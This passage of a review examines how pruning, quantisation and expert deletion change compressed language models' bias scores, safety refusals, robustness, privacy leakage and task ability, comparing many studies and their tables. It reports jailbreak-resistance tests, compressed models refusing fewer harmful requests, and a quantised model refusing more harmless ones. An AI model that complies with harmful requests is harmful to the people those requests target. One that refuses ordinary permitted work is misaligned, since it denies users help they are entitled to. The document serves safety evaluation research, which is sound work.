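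The wording of the prompt also affects measured bias. Paxton and colleagues tested the 50 quantised models with five versions of the instructions, and the number of biased answers moved in the same direction under all five for only 14 models. The scoring method has an even larger effect on abstention. Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" for 0.6% of ambiguous BBQ questions when they scored the text of each answer, but 47.8% when they scored the answer letters. A small change in bias under one prompt and one scoring rule is therefore weak evidence that compression made a model more or less fair.

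### Fairness scores that rise as a model fails

*TrustLLM*'s fairness score covers more than BBQ does, but it can also rise when a model loses ability. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used TrustLLM to test pruned models. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda.

| Version | Fairness | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 36.03% | 81.29% |
| 50% unstructured | 31.76% | 77.18% |
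| 4:8 pattern (four of every eight weights removed) | 46.19% | 74.98% |
| 2:4 pattern | 72.04% | 59.61% |

The pruned version with the worst ethics score has by far the best fairness score. It seems unlikely that the same pruning made the model much worse at judging right and wrong but twice as fair.

The way *TrustLLM* measures disparagement may partly explain this. The model predicts people's incomes from census records, and a statistical test checks whether its predictions are related to sex or race. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of a relationship at least as strong arising by chance if none existed. A model that predicts the same income for everyone gets the highest possible score, and one that guesses at random gets 50% on average. A model that predicts incomes accurately may score close to zero, because income is related to sex in the records.

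A second part of the score measures whether the model stays neutral when told to choose between things on which it should have no preference. A model can appear neutral because it no longer follows the instruction to choose, and von Rad and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own results. In their test, the dense Llama-3.1-8B never stayed neutral when pressed to state a preference, but after 2:4 pruning with Wanda it stayed neutral 44% of the time.

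Yet von Rad and colleagues' overall fairness result for this model was the opposite of Lin and colleagues'. The average of the three parts of their score fell from about 66% for the dense Llama-3.1-8B to 59% after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, whereas Lin and colleagues report a rise from 36% to 72%. The two studies used different calibration text (C4 and WikiText), but the dense model doesn't use any, so this can't explain the 30-point gap between its scores. The income test is one possible source of instability. In von Rad and colleagues' results, its score for race was 97 for the dense model, 6 after 50% pruning with SparseGPT and 71 after 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT. They also label lower values on this test as better, although their average treats higher values as better.

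Lin and colleagues' results for other models are further reason to doubt that a high fairness score means fair behaviour. Pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lowered Gemma-1.1-7B's score from 44.73% to 36.23% but barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's. Among unpruned models, Qwen2.5 scored 71.82% with 1.5 billion parameters but 28.33% with seven billion, and Llama-3.2 scored 70.81% with one billion but 43.30% with three billion.

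Including such a fairness score in an average can hide serious losses in the other scores. Lin and colleagues' overall trustworthiness score for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 59.5% to 55.3% after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, but the average of the three scores other than fairness fell from 67.4% to 49.7%.

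## Refusals, robustness and privacy after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, to cope with unusual input and to protect private information. Pruning can damage all three, although one study found that light pruning made two chat models refuse more harmful requests. Quantising to 4 bits usually does less damage than removing half the weights, but researchers disagree about how quantising affects refusals.

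### Light pruning and more refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights from three chat models with seven billion parameters each. They gave each version 2,250 prompts, combining 225 harmful requests with ten ways of trying to defeat a model's safeguards. They used a version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 150 hand-labelled responses, to identify refusals.

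Llama-2 Chat, which had the highest refusal rate before pruning, improved most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. The rate was highest at 20% sparsity, but the benefit reversed at 30%. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly changed. Garbled answers can't explain the increase, because the researchers counted a failed attempt to help as a non-refusal.

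Two further tests of Llama-2 provide little support for the idea that pruning reduces harmful answers. On 5,720 prompts based on another set of harmful requests, the dense model refused all but 21 and the version with 20% sparsity refused all but 14, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test of ten requests, the dense model gave four harmful answers and the version with 30% sparsity gave none. Hasan and colleagues call this significant, but according to an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. At 40% sparsity, the model again gave four harmful answers.

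The benefit also came with very little compression. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in such a model, so removing 20% of those weights shrinks the total by only 6–7%. Removing 20% of the weights from every layer raised refusals less.

### Why refusals might rise

Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning reduces overfitting, which helps the model handle unfamiliar prompts. They found that pruned models concentrated their attention on fewer tokens. The share of attention between parts of the harmful request, rather than between the request and the surrounding text, was highest at 20% sparsity, as was the refusal rate. But this share only ranged from 2.6% to 3.3%, and a match across four sparsity levels of one model doesn't show that attention caused the refusals.

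Hasan and colleagues' other evidence comes from linear regression, where removing the 30% of weights with the lowest Wanda scores reduced the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings, by at most about 2%. Linear regression is very different from a chat model refusing requests. In image classifiers, most of the benefit that Jin, Carbin and colleagues found came from retraining, which Hasan and colleagues did not do.

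A simpler explanation is that pruning made Llama-2 more likely to refuse anything that looked suspicious. Hasan and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not test harmless requests. Kaya tested them after quantisation in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). A 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, but also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style.

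Light pruning doesn't always increase refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning of Llama-3.2-1B produced a "safety refusal erosion rate" of 9% at 10% sparsity and 14% at 20%. Hasan and colleagues used a different model and a different pruning rule, and either difference could explain why they found the opposite.

### Broken text that counts as harmless

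Heavier pruning can make a model look safer because the model can no longer write coherently. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used four methods to prune Llama-2 and Tülu-2, an instruction-trained version of it, at sparsities from 10% to 60%. They gave the models prompts likely to draw out toxic or disrespectful text and scored the continuations with automatic classifiers. With magnitude pruning, the toxicity scores fell almost to zero, but by then the output was no longer recognisable language, and the classifiers scored it as harmless.

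In tests where the model chooses between social groups, however, bias stayed level or rose with sparsity, except under magnitude pruning. Bias also changed for particular groups in ways the average did not show, even after 8-bit quantisation. In Llama-2 13B, LLM.int8() raised the bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered that for combinations of race and gender by 1.2.

At about 40% sparsity and above, the pruned models behaved quite differently from the originals, while quantised models largely kept their original levels of toxicity, bias and accuracy. According to Abbas and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) also found moderate quantisation largely harmless across eight dimensions of trustworthiness. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

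### Safety scores at 50% sparsity

Von Rad and colleagues report that a compressed model's performance on ordinary tasks does not predict its safety. Across 17 compressed models, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation.

The safety score averages the results of three tests: resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards, refusal of plainly harmful requests ("misuse"), and handling of harmless requests that sound harmful. The table compares the misuse results with the combined score.

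| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, misuse refused | Llama, combined retention | Qwen2.5-7B, misuse refused | Qwen, combined retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 87.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Wanda, 50% | 77.9% | 101% | 85.9% | 77% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 80.1% | 101% | 81.9% | 78% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 96% | 83.8% | 89% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3% | 99% | 79.4% | 92% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.1% | 98% | 89.4% | 93% |
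| GPTQ, 4-bit | 88.7% | 84% | 87.9% | 87% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 87.3% | 102% | 89.6% | 96% |

Every pruned model refused fewer misuse requests than its original, while the quantised models' refusal rates stayed within about three points of the originals'. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama refused 60% of misuse requests, down from 87%, but its combined safety score fell by only 4%.

Misuse refusal does follow performance. Its correlation with performance is about 0.83, compared with −0.04 for the combined score. The apparent independence of safety and performance therefore comes from the other two tests, and the one on defeating safeguards is unreliable. Its automatic classifier agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 responses. The published results also repeat values in unrelated places. For example, both dense models score 86.97% on the safeguards test, and dense Llama has the same score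 on the misuse test. That figure can't be a share of the 1,300 prompts listed for the safeguards test, since 1,130 correct would give 86.92% and 1,131 would give 87.00%. Someone may have copied figures from one column to the other.

### Robustness and moral judgement

Lin and colleagues also used *TrustLLM*'s tests, and their robustness results are clearer. The table shows each model's score before pruning, after unstructured pruning with Wanda, and after Wanda pruning in the 2:4 pattern.

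| Model | Robustness | Ethics | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 68.9% → 64.4% → 59.3% | 82.2% → 80.9% → 73.1% | 60.1% → 56.9% → 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% → 61.0% → 47.3% | 81.3% → 77.2% → 59.6% | 49.2% → 51.6% → 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 61.0% → 56.5% | 83.8% → 84.4% → 82.2% | 41.5% → 38.4% → 39.5% |

All three models became less robust, and Llama lost more than 10 points even without the stricter 2:4 pattern. Changes in ethics scores varied more by model. With the 2:4 pattern, Llama lost 22 points and Qwen lost less than two.

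Lin and colleagues conclude that quantisation preserves trustworthiness better than pruning, but they mostly pruned and quantised different models. Qwen2.5-7B is the only model that allows a direct comparison, and its results support their conclusion. Its robustness was 67.7% with 4-bit AWQ and 68.1% with 4-bit GPTQ, both slightly above the dense model's score.

Von Rad and colleagues found a similar loss in Llama, which kept 84% of its robustness after 50% pruning with Wanda and 73% with the 2:4 pattern. But their pruned Qwen models kept 96–97%, while Lin and colleagues' Wanda-pruned versions kept 91% and 84%. One of von Rad and colleagues' tests, which measures how a model copes with altered instructions, doesn't help the comparison because every version of both models scored 70–72%, including those that had lost most of their other abilities. Llama's largest loss was on requests that call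 for an outside tool, where its score fell from 68% to 48% at 50% sparsity and to 29% with the 2:4 pattern.

On the ethics tests, Llama pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda improved from 63% to 68% at judging everyday behaviour but worsened from 99% to 90% at choosing between actions. Its score for awareness of its own role and abilities fell much further, from 81% to 55%, which accounts for most of the decline in the combined ethics score.

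Neither of the two main 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, is consistently more reliable. Lin and colleagues found GPTQ more reliable. On Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ lowered robustness from 66.4% to 58.8%, while robustness with GPTQ was 67.2%. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on Llama-2 13B, where GPTQ at 4 and 3 bits lost more than 10% on deliberately misleading text and AWQ did not. Part of GPTQ's loss came from answers that fitted none of the permitted labels, which Lu and colleagues counted as errors. The model may have become worse at following the answer format as well as at resisting misleading wording.

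### Privacy

A model can protect privacy by declining to answer or by no longer knowing the information. Von Rad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show why these need separate measurements. Pruning with Wanda to 2:4 sparsity reduced the share of privacy-sensitive requests that the model handled appropriately from 65% to 27%. On another test, which used prompts designed to extract personal details from a public collection of company emails, the same pruning reduced full disclosure from 11% of 400 cases to 1.25% and raised refusals from 64% to 92%. The pruned model may also have forgotten some of the emails, since pruning can reduce verbatim memorisation.

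Their combined leakage score can improve when a model discloses more, because it averages the refusal rate with two disclosure rates and counts a higher average as better. After 50% pruning with SparseGPT, Llama's full disclosures fell from 11% to 5.75% and its refusals rose slightly, yet its leakage score worsened from 31.4 to 26.5. Subtracting both disclosure rates from 100 before averaging makes the score improve after pruning, from 78.1 to 83.6.

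Pruning does not always reduce leakage. Qwen2.5-7B disclosed details in 3.5% of cases before pruning and in 6% after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, a difference of ten cases. The quantised Llama models did so in 6–12.5% of cases, compared with 11% for the original. Lin and colleagues' privacy scores, which cover attitudes to private information and responses to privacy scenarios, also show no consistent pattern across models.

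### Whether 4-bit quantisation weakens refusals

Quantised models mostly did well in these comparisons, but some studies have found quantised models that refused far less often than the originals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantised versions of six models. Of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ, seven had refusal rates 12 to 68 percentage points below the original model's, even though measures of text quality held steady or improved.

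*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that standard 4-bit quantisation had little effect on safety for most models, according to Abbas and colleagues. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, had larger effects. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantised versions and found no method that was consistently safest, according to Kaya's summary.

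Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Abbas and colleagues quantised their eight small models to NF4 and tested them with the same requests and refusal detector. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 percentage points and Llama-3.2-1B's by 0.4. Refusal rates fell by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight models and rose significantly in none.

The quantisation method matters too. When Kadadekar used a language model to judge refusals, the largest change was 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ, but under 3 with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on personal computers. When Kadadekar counted refusals directly, the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B, which barely changed in Abbas and colleagues' NF4 test, fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. However, the model's text-quality score rose by more than 8 points in both cases, which would be a surprising effect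 of rounding. A difference in how the software formatted the prompts might explain both changes.

Even the same compression method can give different results on the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 23 percentage points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ version, made with different software and tested on different prompts, showed no such drop.

The choice of detector can greatly change the measured size of an effect. For the Q4_K_M version of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's keyword detector and language-model judge differed by 65 points on how often the model refused. The average loss that Abbas and colleagues first measured also shrank when human labels were used. But detector error probably doesn't explain Kadadekar's main result. A second language model relabelled 11,470 responses, matched the first on 90% of them and confirmed all seven losses. No human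 checked these labels, though, so the two judges could share a bias.

Kaya tested whether these shifts come from rounding in particular or would follow any change to the weights of the same size. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, a 4-bit model has the weights W + E. Kaya built further versions with weights

W + t · E

where t ranged from −1, which reverses the error, to 2, which doubles it. Other versions replaced E with a shuffled copy or with random noise of the same size.

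Quantising Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits reduced the share of 400 harmful requests it complied with from 45.0% to 34.8%. On a different test, 4-bit quantisation raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful responses from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model showed no significant change. Replacing the actual rounding errors with shuffled or random ones moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the actual errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed the shift roughly in proportion. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore caused the effect, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in how often they refuse.

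Kaya studied only three small models, and the size of the Qwen result is uncertain: based on human labels, all by Kaya, the estimated rise is 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. A similar experiment could test Hasan and colleagues' result for light pruning. It would change Llama-2's attention weights by as much as pruning does, but with the changes shuffled, and check whether refusals still rise.

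Compression can also weaken refusals without changing the weights. Many systems save memory by rounding the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested this on 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

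## What reduces the loss, and whether a pruned model beats a small one

Developers can limit the damage from pruning by choosing calibration text that resembles the model's intended use, or by retraining the pruned model. Both remedies mostly restore the abilities they target. Even then, a smaller dense model or a 4-bit version of the original often does better in the same amount of memory.

### Choosing among ordinary English texts

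Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, drew ten samples from each of five English sources. They used each sample to compress nine models with four methods, producing 1,800 compressed models. For pruning, they used the 2:4 pattern. The table shows the average results for LLaMA-7B. The dense model scored 64.3% across ten tests, mostly of common sense, and had a perplexity of 5.68.

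| Source of calibration text | SparseGPT, accuracy | SparseGPT, perplexity | Wanda, accuracy | Wanda, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 53.9% | 11.06 | 52.4% | 11.57 |
| RefinedWeb (filtered web pages) | 54.0% | 10.91 | 52.2% | 11.55 |
| RedPajama (web pages, books, code) | 53.3% | 10.71 | 52.7% | 11.38 |
| News articles | 52.5% | 11.32 | 52.4% | 11.31 |
| Wikipedia | 52.0% | 9.96 | 52.4% | 11.04 |

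No source of calibration text recovered much of the 10 to 12 points lost. With SparseGPT, calibrating on Wikipedia gave the best perplexity but the worst accuracy. The perplexity test also consists of Wikipedia articles, so a developer who relied on it would choose the text that preserved accuracy least.

Pruning was more sensitive to the sample than quantisation. Depending on the model, average accuracy differed between the best and worst of the 50 samples by 2.4–4.8 points with SparseGPT and by 0.6–2.9 points with Wanda. For the two quantisation methods, the difference was at most 1.6 points. Scores on single tests varied more. Across ten samples from C4 alone, LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT scored between 66.4% and 73.0% on BoolQ.

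### Calibrating on worked problems

Calibration text chosen for a particular ability can recover much more of the loss. Von Rad and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two models to 50% sparsity, once with C4 and once with equal numbers of training examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge. The last column shows how much of the loss was recovered by changing the text.

| Model | Test | Dense | C4 | Problems | Loss recovered |
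|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 76.8% | 36.9% | 55.0% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 30.2% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 61.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HellaSwag | 79.1% | 71.7% | 70.9% | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 86.7% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 75.6% | 43.2% | 59.0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8% | 66.7% | 66.1% | None |
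| Qwen2.5-7B | HellaSwag | 80.4% | 75.4% | 71.1% | None |

The study's headline gain of up to 50% is a relative increase, from 36.9% to 55.0% for Llama on GSM8K. The model still scores almost 22 points below the original.

The calibration examples came from the training sets of the same tests, so the gain on unfamiliar kinds of problems may be smaller. Llama's improvement on MMLU, which was not in the calibration text, suggests a wider benefit, but Qwen showed no such benefit. Qwen's loss on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, nearly doubled.

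Calibrating quantised models on the same problems helped little and sometimes made them much worse. With AWQ at 4 bits, Qwen's HellaSwag score fell from 79.6% with the usual calibration text to 54.7% with the problems.

### Retraining after removing layers or neurons

Structured pruning does more damage, so developers usually follow it with a lot of training. Minitron, a method from Nvidia, prunes a model to about half its size and then trains it to reproduce the original's outputs. Von Rad and colleagues tested two four-billion-parameter models made this way from Llama-3.1-8B. One has half as many layers as the original, and the other has the same number of narrower layers. They estimate that the process used about 194 billion tokens, roughly 100 billion of them to prepare the original model for its role in the training. The table compares these models with one pruned with Wanda and not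 retrained.

| Test | Dense | Wanda, 50% | Minitron, fewer layers | Minitron, narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4% | 40.6% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 19.5% | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| Questions in 15 languages | 56.0% | 40.7% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 79.2% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.3% | 20.7% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
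| Misuse requests refused | 87.0% | 77.9% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Academic knowledge in English recovered almost completely, but mathematical ability only partly. The model with fewer layers did slightly better on MMLU but much worse on GSM8K. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so removing layers may limit how many steps the model can carry out for each token.

The recovery was also uneven across languages. On the multilingual test, after correcting for guessing, the model with fewer layers kept 91% of its score in English, but 57% in the nine other well-resourced languages and 46% in the five with less training text. Training on mostly English text would produce this pattern.

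Both Minitron models refused fewer than half as many misuse requests as the model pruned with Wanda, and followed instructions less well. Pruning may not be the main cause, because a model has little chance to relearn refusals unless its new training includes requests it should refuse. Developers who retrain a pruned model therefore need to include safety training and test refusals again.

Low-Rank Clone, which compresses the weights gradually during distillation instead of deleting parts at the start, used only about 20 billion tokens. Its four-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-7B kept 91% of the original's instruction-following score, about twice the share the Minitron models kept. But versions made from two models with three billion parameters each kept only 60% and 41%, so the advantage may come more from the original model than from the method. The version of Qwen2.5-7B was still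 weak at hard mathematics, scoring 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 75.6% for the original and 42.6% after Wanda pruning without retraining.

### Deleting whole experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. Deleting whole experts therefore saves memory on ordinary hardware, unlike deleting scattered weights.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by its average contribution on the calibration tokens it receives:

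score of expert j = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖

Here gⱼ(x) is the weight the router gives the expert for token x, and ‖fⱼ(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens with a contribution of 0.2 each, and another handles 10 tokens with a contribution of 2 each. A rule based on total contribution would delete the second expert, because its total is 20 and the first expert's is 200. REAP uses the average contribution per token, so it would delete the first expert instead. This protects experts that do specialised work, but an expert that receives no calibration tokens scores zero, even if it is important for other text.

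The next table shows average scores before and after REAP removed half the experts. For coding and mathematics, the researchers used calibration text of the same kind as the test.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8% → 54.1% | 88.7% → 85.7% | 72.1% → 50.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% → 51.5% | 88.2% → 85.7% | 74.7% → 55.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% → 61.9% | – | 75.0% → 69.2% |
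| Kimi-K2 | 63.1% → 62.4% | – | 78.0% → 64.3% |

The pruned models mostly kept their coding and mathematics ability, but their scores on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 22 points. Calibrating on C4 improved the multiple-choice scores only slightly, so mismatched calibration text doesn't explain most of that loss. It also made coding ability collapse, and some models scored zero on coding.

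In *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), Jha measured more directly what a model pruned mainly for coding loses outside coding. REAP removed 128 of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using calibration text that was 70% coding and 30% general. The score on HumanEval+, a coding test, barely changed, from 89.0% to 89.6%, but on MBPP+, a larger coding test, it fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity rose by 2% on code and by 131% on general conversation, despite the general text in the calibration sample.

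Light retraining recovered about half of the loss from heavier pruning. The best rule for choosing experts differed between models. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a simpler rule based on the router's probabilities beat REAP by 12.8 points in coding, so developers can't assume that a rule tested on one model will suit another.

Specialised pruning carries similar risks in medicine. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned four models using biomedical calibration text. They then had three language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Moderate pruning did not immediately increase hallucination on biomedical text, but extreme pruning did. In the general domain, task performance and faithfulness fell quickly. Chrysostomou and colleagues' finding that pruned models write more faithful summaries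 therefore doesn't extend to every kind of pruning.

### Calibrating in the user's language

In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested how the language of the calibration text affects expert pruning. They used REAP to prune four models with English text, Lithuanian text or an equal mixture. When they removed a quarter of the experts using English text, reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B kept 93.3% accuracy in English but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, below the 25% expected from guessing.

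The next table shows averages over the four models with a quarter of the experts removed. Loss here is the average error in predicting Wikipedia text. The last two columns show the share of each language's routing that had gone to the deleted experts.

| Calibration text | Rise in loss, English | Rise in loss, Lithuanian | Routing removed, English | Routing removed, Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
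| English | 5.2% | 55.2% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Lithuanian | 5.6% | 3.2% | 15.3% | 12.2% |

Switching to Lithuanian text removed most of the harm to Lithuanian while barely harming English. The mixture worked nearly as well as Lithuanian alone. The last layers may explain the difference between the languages. There, just eight experts receive 55–72% of the routing for Lithuanian, but only 19–39% for English. Deleting one of those eight does more harm to Lithuanian because English text can be routed to many others.

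Changing the calibration text did not make heavy pruning safe. When half the experts were removed, one model collapsed whichever text was used, and the other three lost 6–15 points of Lithuanian comprehension even when calibrated in Lithuanian.

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about English text. When they pruned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moderately, English text worked about as well as text in the test language, and it did worse only under aggressive pruning. But all seven languages in that study, such as German and Japanese, are plentiful on the web. Lithuanian, by contrast, makes up 0.17% of a recent web archive, compared with 42.6% for English. The studies also used different models and pruning rules, so the amount of training text may not be the only reason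 they disagree.

### Pruning and quantising together

Combining the two methods does not always produce the sum of their separate losses. Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, tested this on small models, mainly Falcon3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, by calculating

interaction = combined score − pruned score − quantised score + original score

An interaction of zero means the losses add up, and a negative value means the combined model did worse than the sum of the losses would predict. On TruthfulQA, the interaction was about +7 points for Falcon and +12 to +14 for Llama. On GSM8K and MMLU, it was −16 to −20 for Falcon, and several combined models got no GSM8K problems right.

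Bouriel suggests that moderate combined compression might help applications that need factual reliability, but a positive interaction doesn't mean the model became more truthful. Suppose the original scores 45%, and the pruned, quantised and combined models each score 35%. If the two losses added up, the combined model would score 25%, so the interaction is +10 points, but the combined model is still 10 points worse than the original.

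The interactions between pruning and quantisation were largest at 20–30% sparsity and faded at 50%, but this fading isn't evidence of less damage. If pruning alone has already cut a mathematics score from 30% to 2%, quantisation can lower it by at most two more points, so the interaction must be small or positive.

According to Rasymas and Kvedaras, *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that expert pruning causes most of the damage when developers combine compression methods in mixture-of-experts models.

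### Quantised models against small ones

A compressed model is useful only if it beats other models that fit in the same memory. Lin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, quantised to 4 bits, with four models of 360 to 500 million parameters trained from scratch. 1.5 billion weights take about 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits, while 500 million take 1 gigabyte at 16 bits. The quantised model scored 63.3% for overall trustworthiness with AWQ and 63.9% with GPTQ, while the small models scored 45.5–51.9%.

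Part of this lead comes from *TrustLLM*'s fairness score, which can rise when a model loses ability. Without that score, the lead is smaller but still clear, with the quantised versions averaging 60.5% and 62.1% and the small models 45.4–53.4%. The lead doesn't extend to privacy, where the smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, scored 48.6% and the quantised versions 39–40%.

### Pruned models against small ones

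Pruned models do much worse in this kind of comparison. The next table compares Qwen2.5-3B with two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The last three rows come from Lin and colleagues, and the other scores come from von Rad and colleagues. The memory figures cover only the weights, and the pruned model's figure assumes a file format that skips zeros.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, dense | Qwen2.5-7B, half pruned with Wanda | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ |
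|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate memory | 6 GB | 7.9 GB | 3.5 GB |
| MMLU | 65.5% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| MATH-500 | 67.4% | 42.6% | 72.6% |
| Questions in 15 languages | 55.6% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| BBQ | 48.9% | 79.4% | 78.4% |
| Ethics | 80.1% | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Privacy | 40.5% | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| Robustness | 68.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

The pruned model is well ahead of the small one only on BBQ, and it needs more memory. Calibrating SparseGPT on worked problems would bring the pruned model to 80.1% on GSM8K, slightly above the small model, but only to 59.0% on MATH-500. The 4-bit model uses the least memory and matches or beats the small model on nearly every test.

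Pruning does worse in the Llama comparison. Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.2% on MMLU and 72.6% on GSM8K, while Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights pruned by Wanda scored 40.6% and 19.5%. The smaller model also scored higher on ethics, privacy and robustness. However, Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning and distilling a larger Llama, so this result counts only against pruning without retraining.

Among the Qwen-3 models, the unpruned four-billion-parameter version solved 84.5% of GSM8K problems. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 79.0% after pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, even though it still had nearly twice as many weights as the smaller model.

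Jha found one case in which pruning beat quantisation at equal memory. Quantising the whole mixture-of-experts model was never worse for coding than deleting experts, as long as the memory allowed at least 3 bits per weight. At about 13 gigabytes, where the full model had to be quantised to 2 bits, the pruned model did significantly better on HumanEval+ when each model had only one attempt. The advantage disappeared when Jha let each model see the error and try once more.
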